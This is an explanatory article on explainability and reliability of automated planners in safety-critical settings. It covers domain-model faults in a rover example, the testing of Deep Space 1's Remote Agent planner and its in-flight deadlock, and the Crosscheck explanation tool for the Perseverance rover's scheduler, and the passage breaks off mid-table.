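# Explainability and reliability of automated planning in safety-critical applications

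## Planners, models, plans and explanations

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of a situation and a goal and returns a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2017) lists space exploration, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control as areas where engineers have applied planners successfully.

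Many of these planners are general-purpose, so the same program can plan for a rover or a road network. Everything specific to the application is in a separate domain model, which describes the available actions, the conditions each one needs and the effects it has. If the model is wrong, a planner that works correctly can still return a plan that causes damage. People who deploy planners therefore have to check the model and the reasoning as well as the plan. The research field of explainable planning tries to help them, mostly by building software that answers questions about a plan.

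### The planning task

In the simplest version, which researchers call classical planning, a state is a set of facts that are true at one moment. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can perform it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. McCluskey and colleagues give the standard notation. An action *a* is applicable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, that is, if all its preconditions are among the facts of the state. Performing it produces the new state

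(*s* \ eff⁻(*a*)) ∪ eff⁺(*a*)

In words: strike out the facts that the action makes false, then add the facts that it makes true.

A problem instance specifies the starting state and goals of one task. A plan is valid if each action is applicable in the state left by the actions before it and the final state satisfies every goal. Engineers usually write the domain model and the problem instance as separate files in PDDL, the field's standard language. Every problem in the application uses the same domain file, so a mistake in that file can affect any plan the system makes.

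Models of real applications need numbers and time as well as true-or-false facts. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues define a state as a set of facts plus the values of numeric variables. They add a metric, a function that scores plans by their duration or by their use of a resource such as energy. PDDL+, an extension of the language, also covers processes and events that unfold over time, such as the time that passes between two phases of a traffic signal.

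### A rover with its arm out

Suppose a rover stands at its base with 10 units of energy and its robotic arm extended. Its operators want a photograph of a rock. The domain model contains three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to rock | at base; at least 4 units | at rock; no longer at base; energy falls by 4 |
| Photograph rock | at rock; at least 2 units | photo taken; energy falls by 2 |
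| Stow arm | arm out; at least 1 unit | arm stowed; no longer out; energy falls by 1 |

The starting state is {at base, arm out} with 10 units, and the goal is {photo taken}. A simple planner searches outward from the start, first through every state one action away, then every state two actions away, until it reaches the goal. At the start, "photograph" is not applicable because the rover is not at the rock. "Drive" leads to {at rock, arm out} with 6 units, and "stow" leads to {at base, arm stowed} with 9. Once the rover is at the rock with its arm out, "photograph" is applicable and leads to {at rock, arm out, photo taken} with 4 units. That state contains the goal, so the planner stops and returns the plan "drive", "photograph". In larger problems, visiting every state would take too long, so planners estimate how far each state is from the goal, often by solving a simplified version of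 the problem, and explore the promising states first.

The plan is valid in the model but damages the real rover's arm, which must be stowed before driving. The model omits this precondition. The safe plan (stow, drive, photograph) is also valid and leaves 3 units of energy, but it is one action longer and uses one more unit, so a planner that minimises either length or energy use will choose the harmful plan. Once an engineer adds "arm stowed" to the preconditions of "drive", the harmful plan becomes invalid and the same planner finds the safe one.

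McCluskey and colleagues propose checking a model's accuracy one action at a time. Wherever an action's preconditions hold in the real application, the action should be possible and should produce its listed effects. The faulty "drive" may well pass this check, because with the arm out the wheels still turn, the rover arrives and the battery drops by 4 units. The fault is that nobody wrote down another effect. Their separate criterion of completeness excludes the faulty model, since it requires every plan the model allows to be an acceptable solution under the project's requirements. That only helps if the requirements include the arm rule, or if somebody remembers it while looking at plans.

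The rule has a real counterpart, and its history shows why validating a model once is not enough. NASA's rover Opportunity, which landed on Mars in 2004, at first drove with its arm stowed under the deck. In November 2005 a shoulder motor showed signs of a broken wire, and if the motor had failed completely with the arm stowed, the arm would have been stuck there permanently. *Opportunity's Arm in 'Hover-Stow' Position* (2006), from JPL, which ran the mission, reports that the team now held the arm above the deck, with less protection, on short, smooth drives and kept the old position for longer or rougher ones. The motor stalled again in April 2008, just after it had freed the arm, according to JPL's *Shoulder Motor Balks on Opportunity Rover's Robotic Arm*. When engineers got the joint moving, the mission's lead scientist, Steve Squyres, said that the team never intended to stow the arm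 again, as the Planetary Society's *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update* reported. An unchanged domain model with the precondition "arm stowed" would have been right in 2004, too crude by 2006 and a danger to the arm after the 2008 stall.

### Four kinds of failure, and what a check of the plan can catch

A plan can also fail when the model is correct but the input about the current state is wrong. Suppose engineers have repaired the model, but the problem instance lists 10 units of energy when the battery holds only 5. The safe plan needs 7. The rover stows its arm and drives to the rock, but its battery runs out before it can take the picture.

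The planner itself may also have a bug and return "photograph, drive", a plan that the model does not allow. Execution can fail even when the model, the input and the plan are all correct. For example, the motor may stall halfway through the stow command, and the rover's control software may start the drive anyway.

Programs called plan validators check a plan against the model by simulating it. A validator starts from the initial state, confirms each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and checks that the goals hold at the end. This catches the buggy planner's error, because the rover cannot photograph a rock it has not reached. It catches none of the other faults, because the validator uses the same model, with its missing rule, and the same problem instance, with its stale battery figure, and finishes before execution begins. Validation can also miss planner bugs. If a planner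 wrongly reports that no plan exists, there is nothing to validate, and an inefficient plan is still valid.

Engineers can extend the check by repeating it during the mission with fresh sensor readings. This would reveal the low battery, and the stalled arm too if a sensor reports the arm's position, but it would not reveal a missing rule. McCluskey and colleagues, citing an earlier survey, call domain models the biggest verification and validation challenge in planning. The rover example suggests that this is because engineers check everything else against the model.

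These failures are not always clearly distinct. If the drive uses 6 units because the wheels slip in sand, one engineer may call it bad luck during execution, while another may say the model's figure of 4 was wrong.

### What "safety-critical" covers

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) applies "safety-critical" to anything that could lead to "severe injury, major damage, or mission failure". Software is safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard or if its job is to control or mitigate one. By this definition the rover's planner is safety-critical, even though no one is close enough to the rover to be hurt. Many engineers use the term more narrowly, for systems whose failure can kill or injure people or harm the environment, and call a system "mission-critical" if its failure would only defeat the purpose of the project.

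The kind of harm a planning error can cause matters when judging evidence about planners. On a spacecraft, an error can lead to the loss of a mission or an instrument. In machine tool calibration, it usually wastes machine time and money or reduces accuracy, while an error in setting traffic signals can hurt people. A team can decide for itself how much risk to take with its own camera, but not with the safety of drivers and pedestrians. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) opens with the claim that the use of planners in safety-critical systems has made explanation more important than ever. This premise is common in the field, but it doesn't specify which kind of harm an explanation would prevent, or how.

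### Explaining the plan, the search or the model

A request to explain a plan can mean different things. An explanation of the plan itself shows how its steps depend on one another. For example, the rover drives to the rock because it must be there to take the photograph. An explanation of the search describes how the planner found the plan, for instance that it tried "drive" before "stow" and reached the goal two actions from the start. An explanation based on the model identifies the rules that led to the plan. For example, the rover's arm stays out because no action in the model requires it to be stowed.

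Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, sort these accounts by audience. People who write planning algorithms need to see the search, mainly for debugging. End users seldom care about the search. Explanations based on the model serve them better, and also serve domain designers, who build the model. For end users the survey adds model reconciliation, which explains a plan by stating where the user's picture of the domain differs from the planner's model. The survey marks reconciliation as not applicable to domain designers, presumably because their picture and the model should coincide, but the rover designer's picture differs from the model. Reconciliation also usually corrects the user's picture, but here an operator who expects the arm to be stowed is right and the model is wrong.

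The reply about the arm is still useful, because it is true and short, and an engineer who reads it will probably spot the missing precondition. Planners with written models can give such replies because their models state each precondition and effect in a form that both people and programs can read. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) adds that a good domain model holds only facts about the domain and no advice to the planner on how to search, so a user can follow it without understanding the algorithm. Most planners are also deterministic, so an engineer can change one rule, run the planner again and attribute any difference in the plan to that rule.

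When a neural network has learned the model from data, people can feed it alternative plans and look at its predictions, but the model contains no written arm rule for them to read. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) studied planners that search with such learned models and found that the search sometimes reaches a plan that works and then drops it for one that fails. In all 82 cases where the researchers could compare the two plans, on two test tasks, the model gave the failing plan the better score. A plan's score alone was not enough to tell whether the plan was bad. The researchers had to execute the plans to find out how often the search dropped a working plan for a failing one, and they concluded that seven of the thirteen planners they tested needed repair. The rover's planner went wrong in much the same way, by preferring a plan that looked better only in a faulty model. A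 written model, however, gives people the chance to find the fault by reading the model and asking questions before the plan is executed.

### Why a readable model is not enough

The rover example has three yes-or-no questions (is the rover at the rock, is the arm stowed, does the photograph exist), which give eight possible states, few enough to check by hand. Thirty such questions give more than a billion. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) describes domains where the model is well defined but its states are too many and too complex to survey. It argues that pointing out differences between two models will not make a plan understandable in these domains.

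A step can also be hard to understand when its purpose lies much later in the plan. Fox and colleagues give an example from an electricity network, where the planner reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because demand in the evening peak, hours later, would be too high for anyone to reconfigure the network. Even if each rule behind that decision were simple to read, an operator looking at the afternoon step would have no obvious way to guess its purpose, and a plan of hundreds of steps may contain many like it. Chakraborti and colleagues treat this problem as separate from disagreement about the model, because a person can have exactly the planner's model but lack the computing power to derive the plan from it.

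Models also tend to become less readable before they are deployed. According to Vallati and McCluskey, in *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models*, developers usually reformulate a model for speed after experts have tested and validated it, and automatic reformulation makes the model harder for those experts to interpret. The deployed version may therefore be hard for anyone to question. People outside the project have even more difficulty. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, warns that explanations drawn from the robot's own model may be of little use to a non-expert whose understanding of the task differs greatly from that model.

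### The 2017 list of questions

Researchers wanted reasoning programs to account for themselves long before they spoke of explainable planning. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) traces the idea to expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules collected from human specialists. Polyak and Tate (1998), in *Rationale in planning*, reviewed ways of storing the reasons for a plan along with its steps. The current field took shape after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable artificial intelligence that was mainly about machine learning. Fox, Long and Magazzeni replied that planning was well placed to meet the same demand, and they set out six questions that a planner's users might ask:

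1. *Why did you do that?* In a long plan the answer may be a later action that this one makes possible. In a short plan the user can see that already, and probably has an alternative in mind.
2. *Why didn't you do something else?* The answer has to show that the user's alternative leads to a flawed plan, or to one that is no better.
3. *Why is your proposal more efficient, safer or cheaper than mine?* Now the user has named a measure, which may differ from the one the planner used.
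4. *Why can't you do that?* This arises when the planner finds no plan. Proving that none exists is hard, and turning an exhaustive search into a short argument is harder.
5. *Why do I need to replan now?* The answer identifies a condition that the plan relied on and that no longer holds.
6. *Why do I not need to replan?* Something unexpected has happened, and the answer must show that the plan survives it.

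An underwater inspection vehicle illustrates the fifth question. At about time 215 in its plan, the vehicle observed that the route between two waypoints was closed. The monitoring software checked this against the plan's required conditions and flagged a move between those waypoints, scheduled for time 401, as impossible. This gave the operators a reason to replan well before the vehicle reached the obstacle.

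Fox and colleagues presented the list as a roadmap. They worked through two examples but did not test the answers on users, and they conceded that there was no clear way to define a good explanation. In a 2026 paper for the field's main conference, Krarup and colleagues still credit Fox and colleagues' 2017 paper with highlighting the importance of contrastive questions, those of the form "why this rather than that?"

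None of the six questions is about whether the model is right. Fox and colleagues describe a request for explanation as an attempt to gain knowledge that the system has and the questioner lacks. In the rover example, however, the operator knows about the arm and the planner's model does not contain the rule. Asking "why didn't you stow the arm first?" could reveal the omission, but only if the operator thinks to ask and takes the answer "because it would use one more unit of energy" as a sign that something is missing.

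## Deep Space 1: testing a planner that could not say why it failed

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine, navigation by photographs of asteroids, and the Remote Agent, a set of programs that could operate the spacecraft from a short list of goals. In May 1999, NASA let the Remote Agent's planner help run the spacecraft autonomously. Nobody on the ground would read a plan before the spacecraft began to carry it out, so the team had to find faults in the planner and its domain model beforehand, by testing. They recorded how they spent their time, and much of it went to working out why the planner had returned no plan.

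### From goals to commands

The operators' goals contained very little detail. Two examples in *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) are to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. A program called the mission manager combined the goals for the next stretch of the flight with the spacecraft's current state and passed this problem instance to the planner. While building the plan, the planner queried the navigation program for a list of asteroids to photograph and the attitude control program for the length of each turn.

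Unlike the rover's plan, which was a list of three actions, a Deep Space 1 plan laid out activities and states as intervals on parallel timelines (one for the engine, one for the camera, one for the direction the spacecraft faced). The domain model specified how the intervals had to fit together. An interval of thrusting, for instance, needed engine standby immediately before and after it, had to fall within a period when the spacecraft held a constant direction, and used 2,416 watts. The planner began with an incomplete plan, added what the constraints required, and undid earlier choices when they led to a conflict. A plan had 15 to 25 activities to execute, and the spacecraft's slow processor took 50 to 90 minutes to produce it.

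A second program, the executive, carried out the plan by breaking each activity into commands. A third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults. After each command, it compared the sensor readings with those its model of the hardware predicted. If they disagreed, it worked out which component had most probably failed and proposed a repair. If no repair worked, the executive dropped the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan that allowed for the failed component.

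Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, distinguish two ways the planner could fail. It could return an incorrect plan, one that broke a requirement, or fail to return any plan within its time limit. A missing plan was less of a threat to the hardware, because the spacecraft could wait in standby indefinitely without harm, but it would have left the executive with nothing to carry out.

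### A few hundred cases out of billions

The testers described each planning problem by 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time, the position of the camera switch, the number of asteroids to photograph and the duration of a turn. Where a parameter had a large or infinite range, a test engineer picked a few values by intuition, such as six turn durations between 30 seconds and 20 minutes. This still left billions of combinations.

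The team's main way of cutting this number down was an all-pairs test set. For any two parameters, such a set includes every combination of their values in at least one case. Suppose there were only three parameters with two values each. That makes eight combinations, but four cases are enough to cover every pair:

| Case | Camera switch | Camera health | Spacecraft faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | healthy | Earth |
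| 2 | on | faulty | asteroid |
| 3 | off | healthy | asteroid |
| 4 | off | faulty | Earth |

Smith and colleagues give the number of test cases as proportional to (*v*/2) log₂ *k*, for *k* parameters with *v* values each. The dependence on *v* must be steeper, since two parameters already make *v*² pairs of values and each case can cover only one of them. The method is practical because the number of cases grows logarithmically with *k*. Doubling the number of parameters adds a roughly fixed number of cases, and a few hundred are enough for a system with eighty parameters.

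An all-pairs case differs from a normal problem in several ways at once, so when it fails the tester cannot tell which difference is to blame. The team therefore built an all-values set too. They started from a baseline problem that the planner could solve and changed one parameter at a time until every value had appeared at least once. For *n* parameters, where parameter *i* has *vᵢ* values, this takes

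1 + Σ(*vᵢ* − 1)

cases, which is the baseline plus one case for each remaining value. The 20 parameters had 73 test values between them, which gives 54 cases. The real set was larger, because the mission's operating rules excluded some combinations (the shortest mission profile never included thrusting, for example) and the team had to generate cases separately for three kinds of situation. They ended up with 119 all-values cases and 126 all-pairs cases.

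When an all-values case failed, the tester knew which value to suspect and could compare the failed run with a successful one that differed only in that value. The team then provisionally blamed the same defect for any failed all-pairs case that shared the suspect value, and investigated further only if the case still failed after the repair. In effect, the testers were asking a contrastive question, why the planner failed on one problem when it succeeded on another. The planner could not generate an explanation, so they built the contrast into the tests, which required extra cases.

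### A checker with its own requirements

As with the rover's missing arm rule, checking plans against the planner's own domain model would not have revealed errors in the model. Smith and colleagues write that there is "little point in validating the model against itself". The team needed a second specification that people could judge without reading the model. They wrote a small set of requirements in first-order logic, a formal language with expressions for "every" and "there is", and asked spacecraft engineers to review English versions.

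The program that compared plans with these requirements loaded each plan into a database and ran the requirements as queries. Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, show how a rule turns into logic. One rule was that the engine's schedule must have no gaps between thrusting and idle segments. Part of it becomes

∀*x* [Idle(*x*) → ∃*y* (Thrust(*y*) ∧ meets(*x*, *y*))]

In words, every idle segment is followed immediately by a thrusting segment. The query would find any idle segment followed by a gap. Checking a typical plan took about two minutes.

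That rule came from the domain model. The program also translated the model's more than 200 constraints and checked plans against them. This check could detect only plans that violated the model, while the separate requirements were meant to detect errors in the model itself. The planner's restricted language had sometimes forced the modellers to split one simple rule into several constraints. The database language was more flexible, so Smith could write the original rule as a single query and test whether the plans still satisfied it.

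The separate requirements could reveal a missing rule only if someone had included it in them. Smith and colleagues concede that the requirements may have been incomplete and that the English versions the engineers approved may not have matched the logic.

Feather and Smith also found that testers needed more than "passed" or "failed". A rule about thrusting holds trivially in a plan with no thrusting, so a rule could pass every test without ever being exercised. The checker therefore reported trivial passes separately, and for other passes it listed the intervals that satisfied the rule. NASA Tech Briefs (2001), which announced that the program was available for licensing, mentions these reports on how a plan met or broke each constraint.

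Each finished plan carried a rationale, a record linking its activities to the constraints the planner had taken into account. The checker compared this record with the constraints it found to apply, which gave the team some assurance that the planner had reached a correct plan for the right reasons. The rationale was a kind of explanation, but when the planner failed to find a plan it produced no rationale, and the testers had only a trace of the search.

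### What the tests found

The team received a new release of the software every six to eight weeks and ran the full set of tests on it. Running and analysing 289 cases took about six work-weeks, or roughly ten cases per working day. Smith and colleagues sorted the defects by the kind of test that revealed them:

| Kind of defect | Found by all-values tests | Found only by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways |
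|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

The two systematic test sets found 74 of the 84 known defects that led to missing or incorrect plans, but only about half of those in the interfaces and the planning engine. The all-values set, which changed one value at a time, exposed most of the defects that caused incorrect plans. It was less effective for missing plans, where 12 of the 32 defects that the two sets found appeared only in all-pairs cases. Smith and colleagues suggest that the planner tends to run out of time when several constraints interact, and that a single unusual value is less likely to cause this. The all-values set also could not help diagnose those 12 defects, because no failed case differed from the baseline in only one value.

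Some defects appeared only with particular combinations of more than two parameters. The team found one by luck during integration, after all-pairs testing had missed it. It depended on the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next session of asteroid photographs and the duration of the turn towards the first asteroid. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker report in *Practical Combinatorial Testing* that later algorithms made it practical to cover combinations of more than two parameters. Such coverage might still have missed this defect, because the three quantities were continuous and a tester would also have had to pick values at which they clashed. Smith and colleagues thought an equation relating the three would have identified those values, but writing it would have required analysing the domain model first.

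### Fifty bugs or one

A tester spent about half a day per cycle starting the tests and the checkers. The checkers could detect that a plan had broken a requirement or had not arrived in time, but they could not identify what had gone wrong in the model or the planner. If an analyst reported only that the planner had failed on fifty cases, Smith and colleagues write, "there could be fifty underlying bugs or just one". A project manager would not know how much work remained, and a programmer would not know where to begin. An analyst therefore had to find the apparent cause of each failure and combine cases with similar causes into one bug report.

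Analyzing incorrect plans took two to three work-days per test cycle. The analyst had the plan to examine, and the checker had marked the intervals that broke the rule. When the planner produced no plan, the analysis took eight to ten work-days. The analyst read the search trace to find places where the planner had backtracked unusually often, or compared the trace with one from a similar problem that the planner had solved.

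A missing plan can have several causes, and they call for different repairs. The goals may be impossible to achieve together, in which case the fault is in the test case. The domain model may rule out something that the real spacecraft can do. The search may be too slow to find a plan that exists, which will always happen on some problems because the number of possible plans grows exponentially. On Deep Space 1, the test software could also give the planner the wrong problem. At least one interface changed with every release, sometimes without notice. Testers discovered some of the resulting errors only during analysis, and then had to fix the test software and rerun and reanalyse the cases.

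The rover example shows what an analyst would have wanted. Suppose the rover's model is now correct and its battery holds 5 units. Stowing the arm and driving to the rock use all 5, and the photograph needs another 2, so the planner returns nothing. It would also return nothing with 4 or 6 units, so a tester who tried all three levels would see three failures with the same cause. If the planner ignores the energy preconditions and starts with 5 units, it returns "stow, drive, photograph" with the battery 2 units below zero at the end, and an engineer can immediately see the shortfall.

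Smith and colleagues cite a method of this kind that Steve Chien published in 1998. The planner skipped the constraints causing trouble and produced a flawed plan, and analysts found the underlying problem faster because they could see it in context. Smith and colleagues also mention a statistical method for finding the steps in a planner's trace that tend to precede failure, and they recommend both methods for future work. The corresponding question in Fox, Long and Magazzeni's 2017 list is "why can't you do that?", which the Remote Agent's testers had needed answered nearly twenty years earlier.

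Instant diagnosis of failures would have saved about two of the 5.6 work-weeks that Smith and colleagues itemise for a test cycle. Reviewing the checkers' output took one and a half weeks, and filing bug reports took another half. The time saved would have been enough to run more cases, but the largest job would still have been updating and debugging the test cases and tools as the model changed, which took three weeks.

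### Late failures to find a plan

Just before the flight, the planner again failed to produce plans. In March 1999 the project asked for changes that led the team to compress its six-day scenario into two days. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that new planner problems turned up outside formal testing during the last months and led to 22 requests for changes. In the vast majority of these, the planner was working correctly but searched without making progress until its time ran out. The compressed schedule had removed the slack between activities, so the planner had to revise its choices far more often. The testers had also assumed that turns lasted at most 20 minutes, but some could take over an hour.

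It was too late to rebuild the test suite, so the team concentrated on the variation that mattered most in flight, which was when a fault might force the spacecraft to make a new plan. This could happen at any of the 172,800 seconds in a two-day period. The engineers used their knowledge of the domain model to identify 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and they tested 88 start times at, near or between them. They found two more bugs and calculated that the planner would fail for about 0.5% of start times, or less than 15 minutes over the two days. They prepared a procedure for that case and left the planner unchanged.

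This was typical of the final months. Any repair could introduce a new fault, and the team had less and less time to test for one, so from January 1999 a review board had to approve every change to the Remote Agent. The board rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. It often preferred to fly with a known bug and choose goals and settings that would not trigger it. A team can do this only if it has already diagnosed the bug, because it has to know which situations to avoid.

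The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues wrote that they still had no objective measure of its reliability. There was no accepted way to measure how much of a domain model a set of tests had covered, and they suspected gaps. In *Software Assurance of Autonomous Spacecraft Control* (2020), Smith, Feather and colleagues later organised the evidence for planning and execution software on a small satellite as an assurance case, a structured argument that the software would operate correctly.

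### An unexpected search in flight

The experiment began on 17 May, and the planner alarmed the team within hours. One display plotted the search's progress against the number of steps taken. A steady diagonal line meant the planner was adding to its plan without trouble, while a line that kept returning to the same level meant it was backtracking, or undoing its earlier choices. The planner had solved what everyone took to be the same problem on a ground testbed the day before, but in flight the line bent away from the diagonal, and the planner was backtracking much more than it had on the ground.

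The plan turned out to be correct. The team later traced the difference to a file of asteroid goals that was not the same on the spacecraft and the testbed, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues were surprised by how much insight such a simple plot gave them, and recommended building more like it. The plot showed the engineers that the planner was running into difficulty, but they had to find the reason themselves. It was also suited to people who knew the algorithm. The spacecraft's operators were less comfortable with the planner than with any other part of the Remote Agent. To reassure them, the team ran an identical copy on the ground, which could predict what the one in space would do as long as both had the same inputs.

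### The deadlock

At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the ion engine was still running after the Remote Agent should have stopped it. The plan called for the thrusting to end, but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan, so the planner was not at fault.

The executive ran several tasks at the same time, and two of them had to exchange signals. One task repeatedly checked a counter for new signals and, if the counter had not changed, went to sleep until the next signal woke it. In flight, a signal arrived in the brief gap between the check and the sleep, so the task missed it and went to sleep anyway. The other task would send nothing more until it received a reply, so each waited for the other indefinitely, in what is called a deadlock. The usual remedy is to make the check and the sleep a single step that no other task can interrupt.

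*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the flight testbed had not produced this error. The error required unlikely timing, and testers do not control the order in which an operating system runs concurrent tasks. A model checker can examine every possible order because it explores every state that a simplified version of the program can reach. This simplified version is also called a model, but it is unrelated to the planner's domain model.

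In 1997 Havelund and colleagues applied a model checker called SPIN to part of the executive. They spent about 12 work-weeks reducing roughly 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, which SPIN then searched in seconds. They found five errors. One had exactly the pattern that later caused the deadlock, a check followed by a sleep with an unprotected gap between them, but it was in a different part of the executive. The study was a trial of the method and did not cover the whole program, and programmers did not write the code that failed in flight until the study had ended.

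After the failure, Havelund's group tried to find the bug without help from the engineers who had already located it. They received the code on a Friday. One half of the group picked out about 700 suspicious lines, partly because they recognised the pattern from 1997, and gave them to the other half without saying what they suspected. By Sunday the second half had built a model in Java and found the deadlock using a tool that translated the model for SPIN.

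Software for explaining plans would not have found this error before the flight or explained it afterwards, because the domain model described engines, cameras and turns, and the fault was in the timing of two tasks inside the program that executed the plan. Such software could have used the domain model to explain correctly why the plan ended the thrusting when it did, but not why the engine was still on, because according to the plan it was off. Of the six questions on the 2017 list, "why do I need to replan now?" comes closest, but answering it requires a program that detects when events have departed from the plan. On Deep Space 1 that was largely the job of the executive, which was stuck.

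The plan was still useful because it specified when the engine should stop, and without a plan nobody would have known that anything was wrong. The diagnosis came from the record of execution. The Remote Agent sent a message to the ground for each significant event, and Bernard and colleagues write that they could tell at once from these messages that the software was still running, that it had not abandoned the plan, and that the problem went beyond one lost command. By late Tuesday afternoon they had found the faulty code.

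The team wrote a fix, but the mission's managers chose not to send it because there had been too little time to test it and the deadlock was very unlikely to happen again. Overnight, the team designed a new six-hour scenario to cover the experiment's remaining goals. During the run on Friday 21 May, a message about the engine's state was lost between the flight software and the Remote Agent, which then had incorrect information about the engine. The error did no harm, and the experiment met all its objectives. However, a plan based on that information could have been valid and accurately explained but still wrong about the engine.

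## The Perseverance rover: explaining why an activity was left out

When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, a planner on the ground was already helping to schedule its days. Since 5 October 2023, an onboard planner built around the same algorithm has controlled the schedule. Scientists and engineers choose the activities, such as a drive or a photograph, and the program sets their times, so its developers at JPL usually call it a scheduler. Unlike the Remote Agent, which sometimes returned no plan at all, this scheduler returns a schedule, but an activity that somebody wanted may be missing from it. JPL built a program called Crosscheck to explain why.

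### One attempt per activity

*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes the input to Copilot, the ground scheduler, as a list of activities, each with a priority, a predicted duration and a set of constraints. An activity may have a window of allowed start times, need equipment that no other activity is using, depend on another activity finishing first, or require the rover to be in a certain state, such as having its drill stowed. Copilot considers the activities one at a time, starting with the highest priority, and schedules each at a time that satisfies its constraints. If it finds no such time, it leaves the activity out. It never moves or removes an activity already placed in that run.

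Copilot also has to manage energy, sleep and heat. Perseverance's nuclear generator produces power continuously, but the rover uses more than it produces whenever its computer is awake, even when idle. The battery therefore charges only while the rover sleeps, and the scheduler has to create sleeping and waking periods of at least a minimum length. Many motors and instruments need heating before and during use, which takes longer when the air is colder. The schedule must not drain the battery below its minimum charge or exceed the limit on total power.

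The scheduler is this simple because the rover's computer is slow. Agrawal and colleagues estimated that the program would run several thousand times slower on board than on a typical laptop, and they allowed 60 seconds for a run. A scheduler that backtracks, as the Remote Agent's planner did, may have to try a huge number of arrangements. Ten activities can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, while a scheduler that never backtracks makes ten placements. The simple design was also easier to analyse. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) gives a formula for the running time in which no term grows faster than the cube of the number of activities, and reports a proof that the program always finishes. Copilot runs on faster computers, but JPL gave it the same algorithm so that its schedules would prepare the team for those made on the rover.

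The disadvantage is that the scheduler can leave out an activity that would have fitted. Suppose drilling takes two hours and may happen at any time between 09:00 and 13:00. A photograph with a camera on the same arm takes one hour and must happen between 09:00 and 11:00. Drilling has the higher priority, so the scheduler places it from 09:00 to 11:00 and then finds no time for the photograph. Starting the drilling an hour later would have made room for both. A user looking at the finished schedule can see that the arm is idle after 11:00 and the photograph is missing, but not that the photograph was left out because drilling was placed first.

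Agrawal and colleagues think that a wrongly placed activity is usually easier to diagnose than an omitted one, because a user can look at the placement and infer which constraint is missing from the model. The user must first recognise that the placement is wrong, as an operator who knew about the arm would have done in the earlier rover example. When an activity is omitted, even a knowledgeable user has no placement to examine.

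### Finding the step where the room ran out

Crosscheck starts by finding the earliest step of the run at which the missing activity would have failed. Suppose a photograph of a freshly drilled hole is 16th in the priority order. Copilot fails to place it at step 16, but the last suitable time may have gone much earlier. Crosscheck could try the photograph at every step from 1 to 16. Instead it uses binary search, which halves the range after each trial:

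| Trial | Photograph tried at step | Activities already placed | Result | Steps still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 to 7 | fails | 1 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 to 3 | fits | 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 to 5 | fits | 7 or 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 to 6 | fails | 7 |

The first failure occurs at step 7, so activity 6 took the last suitable time. The number of trials grows with the logarithm of the number of activities, so seven trials are enough for a plan of a hundred activities.

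*Ground-Based Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) explains how a planner can use this result. To make room for the photograph, the planner can change the constraints on activity 6, an activity placed before it, or the photograph itself. Changing activities 7 to 15 will not help, although one of them may cause a new failure once the planner has dealt with activity 6.

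Binary search gives the right answer only if an activity that has stopped fitting never fits again at a later step. This is usually true, because each new activity takes up time, equipment or energy. It also helps that Copilot never moves an activity after placing it. Activities 1 to 6 are scheduled at the same times whatever comes after them, so each trial reproduces the original run up to that step.

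Dependencies and state requirements break the assumption. If the photograph needs the drill stowed and activity 5 stows it, the photograph fails at the first five steps and fits at the sixth. Crosscheck therefore ignores such a requirement until the trial includes every higher-priority activity that could satisfy it. Otherwise, if activities 3 and 5 could both stow the drill but activity 3 could not be scheduled, Crosscheck would report the requirement as the cause before trying activity 5.

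Heating might also violate the assumption. Activities that use the same part of the rover can share a preheat, and some heaters are allowed to run only at certain times of day. Suppose the camera cannot be heated for the photograph alone, but activity 4 warms it at a permitted time and the scheduler can extend that heating. The photograph then fails at steps 1 to 4, fits at steps 5 and 6, and fails again once activity 6 occupies the camera. Binary search would try steps 8, 4, 2 and 1, find that the photograph fails at each, and report that it fails by itself because of its heater. In the original run, however, activity 4 had already solved the heating problem, and activity 6 kept the photograph out. Agrawal and colleagues describe no exception for shared heating. How often this would matter depends on the plans.

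### Finding the constraints that clash

Once Crosscheck has the step, it looks for the constraints that conflict there. For each kind of constraint the scheduler computes "valid intervals", which are continuous stretches of time in which the constraint holds for as long as the activity lasts. It then looks for a time that all the constraints permit. Suppose the photograph takes 30 minutes, the camera is on the rover's mast, and the permitted times between 09:00 and 18:00 are these:

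| Constraint | Permitted times |
|---|---|
| Scientists' window for the photograph | 10:00–13:00 |
| After the drilling, which ends at 12:00 | 12:00–18:00 |
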